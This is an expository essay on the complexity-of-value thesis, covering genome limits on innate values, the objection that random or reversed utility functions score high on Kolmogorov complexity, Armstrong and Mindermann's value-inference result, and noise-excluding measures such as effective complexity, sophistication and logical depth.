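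When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get these existing rewards. Adding planning to the old system was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around a single aim. Yudkowsky writes that one utility function "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". People therefore enjoy chocolate, music and sex with contraception whether or not these lead to more children.

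The thousand is a figure of speech, and a separate drive needn't take many bits to describe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests that the true number is large, since people rely on most of their values without noticing. However, it counts as a value any criterion by which people consistently prefer some options to others, which includes means as well as ends.

A more abstract argument is that simple values are a small minority of possible values, just as compressible strings are a small minority of all strings. *Complexity of value* infers from this that attempts to reduce all values to one principle will probably fail. But this inference works only if human values resemble a random draw from the possible ones. Most possible sequences of planetary positions are incompressible too, yet a few laws of motion describe the real ones. Evolution involves a lot of accident, so the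 comparison with a random draw is more reasonable for values than for planets, though not exact.

The simple principles that philosophers have proposed also seem to go wrong when applied without limit. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a "Golem Genie" that enforces one moral theory throughout the universe, exactly as stated. Told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. A machine told to minimize human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from our negative reaction to the first case that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. These cases count against particular theories but can't rule out a simple principle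 that nobody has thought of yet.

### A ceiling from the genome

If people evolved to have some innate values, the size of the genome limits how complex those values can be. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and takes two bits, so the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. If only a tenth of the genome affects how the body works, the limit falls to about 620 million bits. The innate values should be much less complex than this limit allows, because the same genes also build livers and bones.

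This estimate leaves out the living cell and womb that a genome needs to produce a person. The ceiling therefore applies to K(innate values | cell and womb), and a description from nothing would have to include both. It would also need a rule for reading a person's values off their brain, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that finding one is itself a hard problem. The estimate also omits everything people learn. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at just one bit each could hold about 16,000 times as much information as the genome.

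A random ranking of 240 million outcomes takes more bits to specify than an entire human genome. A random ranking can therefore score higher than innate human values, even on the most generous estimate of their complexity.

Language models can now predict many human moral judgements. Their success is compatible with human values that take hundreds of millions of bits to specify, because a large model can store far more information than a genome does. The models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and K(U | human writing) may be small even if K(U) is not. Some people see the models' success as evidence that human values were never very complex, but accurate predictions from a model much smaller than the genome would be better evidence.

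In principle, human values could have a description far shorter than the genome. *Complexity of value* considers a tiny program that simulates whole evolutionary histories, produces a hundred billion intelligent species, and picks one that resembles humanity. Specifying which one to pick would take only about 37 bits. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so if such a program exists, human values have low Kolmogorov complexity. *Complexity of value* excludes the program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard all those species. In practice, then, the thesis covers only descriptions that someone could acceptably use, which makes it weaker than the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity.

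### Might reflection simplify human values?

Wei Dai, a programmer who often writes about ethics and AI, challenges the thesis on the grounds that people don't endorse all of their drives, even if evolution may explain why they have them. Suppose someone's actual values are those they would hold in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting their intuitions and principles until the two agree. Dai sees no reason, from evolution or elsewhere, that those values must be complex. Some of the brain's complexity is surely irrelevant to what a person values, such as a Tourette's patient's tendency to curse at random, or exactly how easily someone becomes addicted to gambling.

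One person responding to Dai asked whether he would really give up boredom, or sympathy for other people. Dai thought he might. He sometimes wishes he didn't get bored so easily. When he asked himself why he would want a future with challenges in it, he suspected that he mostly wanted to be seen as someone who likes a challenge. He thinks a person needs a reason to turn a drive into a value, and that having the drive isn't reason enough.

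Another response relies on the counting argument. Brains hold a great deal of accidental detail, so expecting it all to amount to one simple goal is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. On this view, anyone who thinks human values are simple bears the burden of proof. Critics ask why simplicity should be rare among the things that matter here. They point out that much of mathematics is simple, and argue that someone has to show that values are more like air molecules than like mathematics.

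A third response is that even utilitarianism, supposedly one of the simplest moral theories, needs many choices to make it exact:

- whether to maximize total or average welfare;
- whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice;
- whether a program that stores a larger number as its "reward" feels more pleasure;
- how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people.

Different answers can lead to very different preferences, and utilitarians have made little progress towards a complete set of answers. Dai replied that this makes every value system complex, so it doesn't show that human values are much more complex than a pleasure maximizer's. Counting bits at least partly supports him, because choosing between total and average utility takes one bit, and 20 such choices take only 20. Defining which physical processes count as pleasure might take thousands of bits, but someone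 who values pleasure among other things needs that definition too.

Some values may tend to survive reflection. A person who wants varied experiences, or wants to protect the people they love, has a reason to resist any change that would remove that desire. But people can resist giving up false beliefs in a similar way, and their resistance is no reason to keep those beliefs.

Reflection may not lead everyone to the same values, either. Someone who starts by guarding against oversimplification could end up with complex values, while someone who starts out convinced that morality must be simple could end up with simple ones. Two people with the same drives would then have very different K(U). Dai concludes that the evolutionary argument can't show that someone who believes their own values are simple is mistaken. The older wiki entry allows for a similar view, that perhaps only some human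 values are morally relevant and those few could be simple enough to state.

### Simplicity as a merit in a moral theory

Some people think we should prefer simple values when we have a choice. Scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, so perhaps people should prefer the simplest moral theory they can bring themselves to accept. In one version of this proposal, a person with several competing value systems should weight them so that the combined utility function has the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

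Taken literally, this proposal would almost always give all the weight to one value system. A program that combines knowledge, friendship and beauty normally has to define all three, but if two of them get zero weight, it only has to define the third. The person would be left with whichever value was easiest to describe. To avoid this, the proposal has to limit which weights are acceptable, and that limit would be the main thing preserving what people care about.

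A more basic reply is that the usual arguments for Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, apply to facts and not to values. Each unnecessary detail in a theory of the planets is another way for the theory to be wrong, but a person who loves both music and mathematics is no more likely to be mistaken than someone who loves only music. This reply is less convincing to people who believe in moral facts that are independent of what anyone wants. They can treat intuitions as evidence about those facts, and a theory with a separate rule for every intuition may be fitting biases in those intuitions.

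Philosophers also disagree about whether one principle can cover all of ethics. Alan Carter argued that it can't. Attfield (2003), in *Biocentric Consequentialism, Pluralism, and ‘The Minimax Implication’*, replies that pluralist theories of Carter's kind either contradict themselves or turn into single-principle theories. A pluralist who adds a rule for settling every conflict between values has one overall rule, but calling it a single principle doesn't make it shorter, because it still has to state each value and how they trade off.

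## The objection that a random utility function would count as rich

The main objection to measuring richness by K(U) is that a random ranking would be among the richest value systems there are. The objection relies on three statements that can't all be true:

1. The richness of a value system is K(U).
2. A random ranking has nearly the highest K(U) possible for the outcomes it ranks.
3. A random ranking isn't rich in any sense worth wanting.

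If richness is K(U) and random rankings have nearly the maximum K(U), then random rankings are about as rich as rankings can be, which contradicts statement 3. Statement 2 is hard to dispute because it follows from the counting argument. So anyone who thinks random rankings aren't rich has to reject the idea that richness is K(U).

A person's values may well take more bits to describe than the random ranker's 8,529, but a random ranking of enough outcomes will exceed the plural valuer's score, whatever it is.

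### Ten good outcomes in a thousand

Suppose 10 of the random ranker's 1,000 outcomes are worth anything. Each outcome is equally likely to come first, so the chance that its top choice is one of the ten is 1%. If this agent had the power to get whatever it wanted, it would therefore have a 99% chance of bringing about something worthless. The chance that at least one of the ten is among its ten favourites is a little under 10%, and on average the highest-ranked of them comes 91st.

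Almost none of the 8,529 bits depend on whether the top choice is good. One order in 100 has a good outcome at the top, and specifying one of those orders takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, fewer bits. A typical random order with a good top choice therefore has a complexity of about 8,523 bits, slightly less than a typical order with a worthless top choice.

Naming the top choice among 1,000 outcomes takes only about 10 bits. The remaining bits describe the order of the other 999, which the agent would never choose while its favourite was available. That order matters if the favourite is unavailable, but it is just as arbitrary as the top choice.

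Another reason to deny that the ranking is rich, which doesn't depend on what is good, is that the random ranker's verdicts have nothing to do with one another. It might rank one outcome 3rd and another 871st even if they differ only by one candle on a birthday cake. If we knew how the plural valuer ordered 999 of the 1,000 outcomes, we could make a good guess about where the last one belongs, but for the random ranker all 1,000 places would be equally likely. Thomas English (2000) describes this problem in general terms. Almost all finite functions are highly random, and anyone who correctly guesses the values of such a function does so essentially by accident.

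### Two senses of "random utility function"

A ranking drawn uniformly at random from all possible rankings is almost certainly complex. But "random utility function" can also mean a function drawn from a distribution that favours short programs, as it does in the online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Random utility function*. The entry's standard example is a draw from the universal prior, which gives each utility function U a weight of 2^(−K(U)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

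Suppose again that the paperclip counter takes 50 bits and the plural valuer 5,000. The paperclip counter is then 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ times as likely to be drawn. Any particular random order of 1,000 outcomes is less likely still, but there are so many that we should also add up their chances. A program for a random order consists of a routine that reads the order's number, followed by the number itself, so the chance of drawing some program of this kind is roughly the chance of drawing the routine. If the routine takes 100 bits, that chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the 50-bit paperclip counter is about a quadrillion times as likely as all the random orders together.

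A draw from the universal prior is therefore most likely to produce something simple, such as a function that gives every outcome the same number. Arbital suggests that one could adjust the draw so that extremely simple programs don't get almost all of the probability.

The entry excludes a function that gives every distinguishable outcome its own random number, because nobody could optimize for it. This narrows the objection somewhat. The random ranker can act on its values because it only has to look up 1,000 outcomes. A list of every distinguishable state of the universe wouldn't fit inside the universe, so no agent could have such values. But an agent could still have a random ranking of a million broad types of outcome.

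According to Arbital, the attainable optimum of a utility function drawn from the universal prior has "near-null goodness" with very high probability. A superintelligent machine with such a function would be morally equivalent to one that makes paperclips. The entry presents this as a statement of the complexity-of-value thesis, whereas *Complexity of value* states the thesis as a claim about how much data a good utility function must contain. The claim about the optimum has not been proved, but it is plausible even for people who think that good values are simple. If Bentham was right about pleasure, and pleasure could be defined in only 100 bits, a random draw would still produce that definition only about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

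A random utility function is probably worthless whether the method of drawing it favours complex functions or simple ones, because good outcomes are rare and neither method makes them more likely. Worthlessness is therefore not a problem specific to high complexity.

The digits of π provide another way to separate complexity from richness. If each of the 1,000 outcomes gets the next ten digits of π as its utility, the resulting order looks just like one drawn from a hat, and its top choice is no more likely to be good. But a short program can calculate the π order, so its K(U) is low, while the K(U) of the random order is high. Someone who saw both orders without knowing where they came from would have no reason to call either one richer.

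A program that tosses a coin each time it evaluates an outcome is also short, but it doesn't compute a utility function, because it could give the same outcome a high number one time and a low number the next.

### The reversed valuer

The other standard counterexample has no noise in it. Since one extra instruction turns a program for U into one for −U, or back again, the two complexities can differ by at most a constant:

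|K(U) − K(−U)| ≤ c

Here c is the length of the instruction that changes the sign, a few bits in most languages. By this measure, the reversed valuer is as rich as the plural valuer.

Reversing only some of a system's values also adds little complexity. Suppose the plural valuer's utility is a weighted sum of 20 goods. Someone could keep the weights but reverse the attitude to any selection of the goods, for example by valuing ignorance and loneliness but also beauty. There are 2²⁰, or just over a million, ways to do this. Specifying which goods to reverse takes 20 bits, so all the resulting value systems, including the plural valuer's own, score within a few dozen bits of one another.

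The reversed valuer responds to every difference between outcomes that the plural valuer responds to, and it makes equally fine trade-offs, so we might reasonably call its values rich but horrible. If they are rich, K(U) measures their richness correctly, and the example refutes only the idea that richer values are better. The random ranker, by contrast, is evidence that K(U) doesn't measure richness.

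### Telling a person's values from their opposite

Reversal also causes problems for anyone trying to learn a person's values from what the person does, as with the losing chess player. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). Every planner has a negative, −p, which reverses a reward function before acting on it, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). If the negative planner gets a reversed reward function, the two reversals cancel:

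(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The two accounts therefore predict the same behaviour and differ only by two changes of sign. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if basic operations such as a change of sign add at most a few bits. In such a language, complexity cannot distinguish a human reward function from its negative.

More observation doesn't help, because the observer in the model already knows the person's whole policy. Any reward function fits any policy if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and follows that policy.

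Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any reasonable account of a person's wants and biases is complex, where "reasonable" means agreeing with human judgements about what is rational. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of the person has to specify how large this bias is for each product, and perhaps for each buyer.

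Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and between people, and that a person's judgements of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without success. Armstrong and Mindermann describe these arguments as mostly qualitative, and their conclusion is a conjecture.

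The conjecture is about the planner and the reward function together, so even if it is true, it doesn't imply that human values are complex. Describing someone who wanted only chocolate and money, but had hundreds of biases, would take many bits even though their reward function was short. Complexity is also a doubtful measure of richness if trivial accidents, such as the order of questions, affect which values we attribute to a person. Some of the bits in that person's reward function would then record those accidents, and would add only the kind of complexity that the random ranker has.

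The machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published its referees' comments on an earlier draft. A key assumption of the paper is that a sensible account of a person contains a lot of information beyond what the person does. One referee called this assumption strong and unjustified, and asked for a limit on the constants, since the results mean little if the constants are large. The referee still expected the central claim to hold, and found the authors' response about the assumption convincing. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

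Other critics say that similar reasoning would discredit Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but someone could instead put the whole history of the universe into the "initial conditions" and add a law that does nothing. They argue that if this possibility doesn't discredit the razor in physics, a contrived planner shouldn't discredit it for values. They also point out that a sensible account might turn out to be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, in which case the contrived accounts would be slightly longer.

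This criticism is reasonable for the contrived accounts but less convincing for the reversed one. If two theories give the same predictions, a physicist who only wants predictions can use either, but a machine trying to help someone has to choose between R and −R because they imply opposite actions. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later essay on the same result, similarly says that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better.

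A man who says he ought to be exercising instead of watching television seems to be telling us something about what he wants. But speaking is also behaviour, and we can learn from it only if we assume that he usually means what he says. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative assumptions*. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

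The problem exists even if the agent is rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone aren't enough to work out all three of an agent's rewards, its beliefs and how much it discounts the future. Even if we know the beliefs and the discounting, the rewards are still uncertain. For example, we can add a bonus for entering each state and a penalty in the next step that cancels it after discounting, and the agent's best choices stay the same.

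These bonuses can be random. With 1,000 states and a random three-decimal bonus for each, the reward function gains about 10,000 bits of complexity, but the agent has no reason to act differently. Measuring utility over whole histories avoids this, because the bonuses and charges add up, on average, to a constant that depends only on the starting state. A measure of richness based on per-step rewards would have to remove the bonuses first.

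Behaviour may also reveal very little of a ranking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies "no-regret" learners, whose performance over time approaches that of the best strategy. In general, watching such a learner shows only which action it prefers in each state. If we only ever saw the random ranker choose its favourite outcome, we would learn about 10 of the 8,529 bits in its ranking. We couldn't tell it apart from an agent with the same favourite and a very simple ranking of everything else. Stronger assumptions can make a fuller estimate possible. For example, we could assume that the agent sometimes chooses worse options, but less often the worse they are.

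### Do people value complexity?

Someone who accepts this objection might still think that complexity and worth are connected, because people seem to like complex things. Dmytry proposed in *Complexity based moral values* that when people compare options morally, they rely on an intuitive sense of how complex each one is.

Dmytry also makes an argument about copies. The complexity of two unrelated strings together is about the sum of their complexities, but two identical strings are barely more complex than one. He thinks moral intuitions behave similarly. Two strangers matter about twice as much as one, while two copies of a person that separated a few minutes ago seem to matter less than two strangers.

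One commenter replied that the complexity is incidental. What people want is for others to be happy for particular reasons, and those reasons turn out not to be simple. People are pleased if you enjoy a painting. They would not be pleased in the same way if you were happy because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars you passed on the way to work was prime. (With 10 red cars and 15 black ones it is 5, so that would be a good day.)

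Dmytry objected that the rule about cars is extremely simple, while recognizing what is in a painting is very hard to program. Another commenter thought he had missed the point, because the cars stood in for a truly complex and arbitrary concept that nobody could write out in a comment. The only complex concepts with short English expressions are ones that people care about, such as "fine art", so an arbitrary value that fits into a short English sentence isn't really complex.

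This is nearly right. The phrase "fine art" is short because the listener already has the concept, so K(fine art | what English speakers know) is small even if K(fine art) is large. An arbitrary concept has no such phrase, so a speaker has to spell it out. The exception is a phrase that refers to a record, such as "the order in which the slips came out of the hat on Tuesday". That phrase is short even though the order is complex, but nobody can apply it without the slips.

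The commenter's point also weakens Dmytry's evidence. The arbitrary values in thought experiments, such as paperclips, prime heaps of pebbles and a wire in the brain, are almost all simple because the author had to describe them briefly. Readers who dislike them might dislike an arbitrary value with a million-bit description just as much, so they may not be reacting to simplicity.

The other commenter then asked whether Dmytry would take a pill that made his happiness depend on a hash function (a procedure that turns any input into a scrambled-looking number) if the function was far more complex than his present sources of happiness. Dmytry answered that hash functions are easy to compute and only hard to reverse, and that a life spent happily breaking codes would be quite respectable. The other commenter replied that hash functions don't have to be simple, and that a function chosen at random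 from those of a given complexity would look like an enormously complicated hash function, not like the ability to recognize images.

Dmytry's notion of complexity already excluded noise. He agreed that pursuing complexity in the literal sense would mean pursuing disorder, and that the way to maximize a person's complexity would be to heat them to the highest attainable temperature or throw them into a black hole. He suggested that by complexity he might mean the size of the representation in someone's head, since people compress random data into the label "random data" and forget the details. That may be true of people, but it makes the measure depend on what the observer finds worth remembering. For example, he would rate an encrypted copy of Shakespeare as complex once someone told him what it was, even if he couldn't tell it from noise.

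Another participant distinguished "our values are complex" from "we value complexity". The first means that K(U) is large, and the second means that U(x) rises with the complexity of the outcome x. Neither implies the other, since a one-line rule can favour intricate outcomes and a long list of preferences can favour simple ones.

### Three replies to the objection

The random ranker's top choice is probably worthless to nearly everyone except the random ranker, not just to us. The 1% figure does not depend on human standards. The ten good outcomes could be the Pebblesorters' favourites, or anyone else's, and the chance would be the same as long as somebody chose the ten independently of the draw. The top choice is the best outcome by the random ranker's own standard, but the same is true of the top choice of the paperclip counter and every other value system with an optimum.

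Someone who gives this reply concedes that a high K(U) is no evidence of worth by anyone else's standards, so they can't argue that human values deserve protection because those values take more bits to describe than a wish for paperclips. The reply also doesn't address the fact that the random ranker's verdicts are unconnected to one another, which an observer could notice without caring about any of the outcomes.

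One reply is that "rich" was never meant to imply "good". A random ranking is rich in the same technical sense in which a random text contains a lot of information. This reply is consistent, and it fully answers the case of the reversed valuer, whose values can be both rich and terrible. But it removes most of what made richness interesting, because a higher score is then no sign of better values.

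Calling a random utility function rich also stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. A recording of radio static takes up more space after compression than an equally long recording of a symphony, but few people would call the static richer. Anyone willing to count random functions as rich could avoid confusion by saying "longer to describe" instead of "richer".

**The measure should leave out noise.** We could accept the objection and replace K(U) with another measure, such as effective complexity, which is the length of a description of an object's regularities alone. The random ranker's order has almost no regularities, so its effective complexity should be close to zero. This seems to be the most promising of the three replies, because it explains what is wrong with the random ranker without requiring us to decide first which outcomes are good.

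Someone still has to say what counts as noise, which was a difficulty for Dmytry's proposal. Even with noise excluded, the reversed valuer would keep its high score, because reversing a value system turns each regularity into another that takes about as long to describe. The elaborate arbitrary valuer would also keep its score, because its pebble code is long and orderly.

Leaving out noise could remove things people care about. A woman may love one particular dog, and prefer one song to another that is just as good, without any general rule that explains why. A commenter on Dmytry's post made a similar point, that there is no obvious reason to expect tastes in food or what people find attractive to be simple. A measure that treats every preference without a pattern behind it as noise will discard these preferences along with the random ranker's.

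## Measures that leave out noise: effective complexity, sophistication and logical depth

A measure that leaves out noise must separate it from structure without relying on a prior judgment about which outcomes are good. Information theory offers three candidates. Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity and Moshe Koppel's sophistication count only the bits that describe an object's regularities, while Charles Bennett's logical depth counts computing time.

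Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use two strings to show what Kolmogorov complexity misses. One consists of *n* random bits. The other has 2ⁿ − 1 bits and records, for each program shorter than *n* bits, whether it ever halts. Both have a complexity of *n*, to within a constant. If *n* is 20, the record covers 1,048,575 programs, but a computer can rebuild it from the number of programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits to state. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. Kolmogorov complexity therefore doesn't distinguish the intricate structure of the record from random bits, which have no structure.

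### Sophistication

Koppel's measure splits an object's description into a model and data. The model is a program *p* that turns data into an output, and the data *d* are whatever the model needs to produce this particular object. In the simplified form that Antunes and colleagues use, the sophistication of a string x is:

soph(x) = min { length(p) : p gives an output for every d, p(d) = x for some d, and length(p) + length(d) ≤ K(x) + c }

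Under the last condition, the model and the data together may be at most *c* bits longer than the shortest description of x. This rules out a low score from a short model paired with wasteful data. The score is the length of the shortest model that meets all the conditions, not counting the data.

The model must give an output for every *d* because otherwise a single model, "treat the data as a program and run it", would work for every object. The data would be the shortest program for x, and every object would have the same tiny sophistication. The definition rules this model out because some programs run forever, so the model gives no output for some data.

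A random string has low sophistication because its model can be "print the data", which takes a few bits, with the string itself as the data.

Kolmogorov had earlier described regularities by sets instead of programs. In that version the model is a set that contains x, and the data are x's position in a list of the set's members. If x is the record of the million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, with a complexity of about 469,000 bits, a good model is the set of all million-toss records with the same number of heads as x. Stating that number takes about 20 bits, and picking out x from the set takes nearly all of the 469,000, so the sophistication is about 20 bits plus a constant.

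The object also has to be a typical member of the set. A record of a million heads is not typical of the set of all million-toss records, because the words "all heads" are enough to identify it, while identifying a typical member takes about a million bits. According to Antunes and colleagues, the versions with sets and with programs differ by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

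### Effective complexity

Gell-Mann and Lloyd use probability distributions as models. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, who made the definition precise, compare the task to that of a scientist who has a single observation x and wants a theory of the process behind it. A theory E gives every possible string a probability. The theory should be simple, so K(E) should be small. It also shouldn't leave too much to chance, so its entropy H(E) should be small. Entropy is roughly the number of bits it takes, on average, to say which string occurred to someone who already knows the theory. The sum is the theory's total information:

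Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E)

A theory E is good for x if x is typical under E and the total information of E is at most K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a small allowance. "Typical" means that E gives x a probability not much below 2^(−H(E)). Ay and colleagues prove that any theory under which x is typical has total information not much less than K(x), so a good theory comes close to the minimum. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among good theories.

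For example, suppose that the random ranker's order takes 8,629 bits to describe: 8,529 for the order's number and 100 for the routine that reads it. Here are three theories of that order:

| Theory | K(E) | H(E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order is equally likely | 100 | 8,529 | 8,629 |
| The top 500 places are fixed and chance decides the rest | 4,862 | 3,767 | 8,629 |
| This exact order is certain | 8,629 | 0 | 8,629 |

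All three are good theories, and the simplest takes 100 bits, so the order's effective complexity is at most about 100 bits. The theory that every order is equally likely would not be a good theory for the paperclip counter, because its total of 8,629 bits is far more than the complexity of an order that a one-line rule produces.

Ay and colleagues prove a similar result for random strings in general. An incompressible string of *n* bits has an effective complexity of at most about log₂*n*, apart from smaller terms. For a million bits, that is about 20. The measure isn't low for every string, since they also prove that at every length some string has an effective complexity close to its length. But such strings are peculiar. Antunes and colleagues note that strings with nearly the maximum sophistication encode which shorter programs halt, and that researchers don't expect them to turn up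 in statistical experiments.

### Logical depth

The logical depth of a string is the time that a computer needs to produce it from a nearly shortest program:

depth(x) = min { time(p) : p prints x and length(p) ≤ K(x) + c }

Ay and colleagues explain that the definition allows *c* extra bits because a program only a few bits longer than the shortest one may run much faster. It would be odd to call an object deep when such a program exists.

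A string of a million 1s is shallow because a short loop prints it in about a million steps. A million random bits are shallow too, because no program for them is much shorter than one that contains the bits and prints them, and that program also takes about a million steps. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) contrasts logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity, which puts random objects on the same level as highly organized ones. A deep string has a short program, but every short program for it takes a long time to run. The choice of computer affects depth more than complexity, because it can multiply depth by some factor but only adds a constant to complexity.

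A fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result known as the slow-growth law. Mondol (2021) explains in *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* that if a fast process could do this, a short description of the shallow object plus the program for the process would be a short, quick recipe for the deep object, so that object wouldn't be deep.

A long history doesn't guarantee depth, though the slow-growth law may appeal to people who think human values are rich because evolution and history took so long to produce them. If that history involved many accidents that no short program can reproduce, the shortest description has to list those accidents, and a computer can print a list quickly. So if the "thousand shards of desire" that Yudkowsky describes are mostly accidents, human values may be long to describe and still shallow.

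### The five test cases again

To apply these measures to a value system, take its ranking of a million outcomes as the string x. Suppose again that the paperclip counter's rule takes 50 bits and the plural valuer's takes 5,000, and give the elaborate arbitrary valuer a pebble code of 5,000 bits as well. If a value system's whole rule counts as structure, the scores are:

| Value system | K(U) | Effective complexity or sophistication | Time that sets the logical depth |
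|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip counter | 50 | 50 | counting paperclips and sorting |
| Random ranker | 18.5 million | about 100 | printing a list |
| Plural valuer | 5,000 | 5,000 | applying the rule to every outcome |
| Reversed valuer | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | the same, plus turning the list upside down |
| Elaborate arbitrary valuer | 5,000 | 5,000 | applying the code to every outcome |

The random ranker is at the top of the scale under K(U) but near the bottom under effective complexity, which answers the objection that a random utility function would count as rich. Effective complexity also gives a sensible score to the order based on the digits of π, which was far below a random order that looked just like it under K(U). Both orders have low effective complexity, the π order because its program is short and the random order because it is noise.

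None of the three measures depends on what the rules are about. The reversed valuer still scores as well as the plural valuer, because reversing the finished list adds only a few bits and hardly any time. The elaborate arbitrary valuer also keeps its score, and it could easily be deeper than the plural valuer if its code required long calculations about each heap.

The table counts the whole rule as structure, but under the exact definitions it usually isn't. One possible model is "treat the data as a program, run it for at most T steps and print whatever it has produced", where T is an enormous number with a short description. Koppel's definition allows this model because the time limit ensures that it always gives an output. The model is very short, and the plural valuer's entire 5,000-bit rule becomes data.

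Ay and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for effective complexity. If a string x meets a technical condition, as most do, its score can't go much above K(K(x)), the number of bits it takes to state x's own complexity, unless x is extraordinarily deep. This means that every nearly shortest program for x needs more steps than, for example, a tower of powers *n*^*n*^*n*… with *n* levels, where *n* is x's complexity. Nobody's values take that long to apply, and stating the number 5,000 takes about 20 bits, so the plural valuer and the elaborate arbitrary valuer would score about as low as the random ranker.

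According to Antunes and colleagues, Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested limiting how long the program for a theory may run. A strict enough limit would restore the plural valuer's score by ruling out the theory that every 5,000-bit rule is equally likely. To calculate a ranking's probability under that theory, a program would apparently have to try up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ rules and see which ones produce the ranking. A time limit doesn't help with Koppel's measure, where the model only has to run the one rule that the data contain. It also makes the score depend on the limit chosen.

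### Which regularities count

A more basic problem with effective complexity, raised by the philosopher James McAllister, is that someone has to decide which regularities matter. *Effective Complexity* (2020), a reply to McAllister, summarizes him as arguing that an object has more than one set of relevant regularities, so it has no unique effective complexity. McAllister concluded that Kolmogorov complexity is the better measure of information. He may be right about information, but Kolmogorov complexity is little help in measuring richness, because it again gives the random ranker the highest score.

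Ay and colleagues consider the dependence on judgement an advantage. They allow constraints that exclude any theory under which an important property would be a coincidence. In their example, a scientist thinks it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137, so she accepts only theories that make a value near that likely. She will tend to assign the universe a higher effective complexity than a colleague who considers the value an accident.

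A constraint on the theory could make the measure count the woman's love for one particular dog. Picking out one dog from a billion takes about 30 bits. If the theory says only that people like her love some dog or other, those 30 bits are noise. If we require the theory to predict her love for this dog, they become structure, and her score rises by about 30 bits.

But the same method works for any feature an observer considers important. An observer who considered every place in the random ranker's order important could accept only the theory that this exact order is certain, and the effective complexity would go back up to 8,629 bits. A single ranking can therefore score anywhere from nearly zero to its Kolmogorov complexity, depending on what the observer cares about. McAllister reached much the same conclusion about strings in general. This is a particular problem for a measure of values,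 because people were supposed to be able to apply it before they agreed on what matters.

### Unstable, conflicting and uncomputable scores

Even without constraints, a small change in the allowance *c* can change sophistication greatly. Antunes and colleagues prove that for infinitely many strings, a slight increase in *c* lowers the sophistication by at least three-quarters of the string's length. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of *c*, not a single number.

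The best model may also differ from the object in more than the noise it leaves out. Antunes and colleagues report that a model and its data can together contain different computational information from the string they describe. The simplest good models can also contain a lot of information about which short programs halt, which we wouldn't expect to find in a summary of someone's values.

Sophistication is measured in bits and logical depth in steps, but Antunes and colleagues show that they nearly coincide when depth is rescaled. The rescaling replaces the running time with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least that long and then halts. The two measures then agree up to logarithmic terms, as long as *c* can also shift by a similar amount. Effective complexity agrees with them in the same sense.

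This agreement has limited practical use. Very short programs can run for an extremely long time before they halt, so a trillion steps and a trillion trillion steps get nearly the same value on the new scale. For objects that a real computer could produce, the measures can give very different values.

Brown and Ventura (2022), in *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity*, give an example that shows how hard it can be to tell even roughly how deep something is. Their example is a string with one digit for each graph (a network of points and links), taken in a standard order. The digit is 1 if the graph has a route that passes through every point exactly once and returns to the start, and 0 otherwise. A short program can produce this string by trying every route, so its effective complexity is low. Whether the string is deep depends on whether P = NP, the open question of whether every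 problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick method for finding them. The string is deep unless P = NP, in which case a fast program for producing it exists. Nobody could say whether a value system that approved of the outcomes matched with a 1 was deep, even though its rule would be only a few lines long.

No program can calculate any of these measures for every string. A short program does prove that a value system is simple as measured by K(U), but a short, slow program doesn't prove that it is deep, because another program of the same length might be fast. Brown and Ventura point out that ruling this out would require running every program up to that length for as long as the slow one takes. For a rule of 5,000 bits, that is about 2⁵⁰⁰¹ programs. Mondol notes that refuting a claim of depth is easier, because one fast program of about the same length is enough.

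### Depth as the worth of art and ethics

Some researchers in computational creativity, the study of programs that produce art, music and other creative work, have nevertheless proposed these measures as definitions of worth. Mondol and Brown set out the approach in a conference paper, *Incorporating Algorithmic Information Theory into Fundamental Concepts of Computational Creativity* (2021), and later in *Computational Creativity and Aesthetics with Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). In Brown and Ventura's summary, an object is valuable if it is deep or sophisticated. It is novel if other objects of its kind are little help in describing it, so that K(x | the others) is close to K(x). Noise counts as novel under this definition, since existing paintings don't help describe a canvas of random dots.

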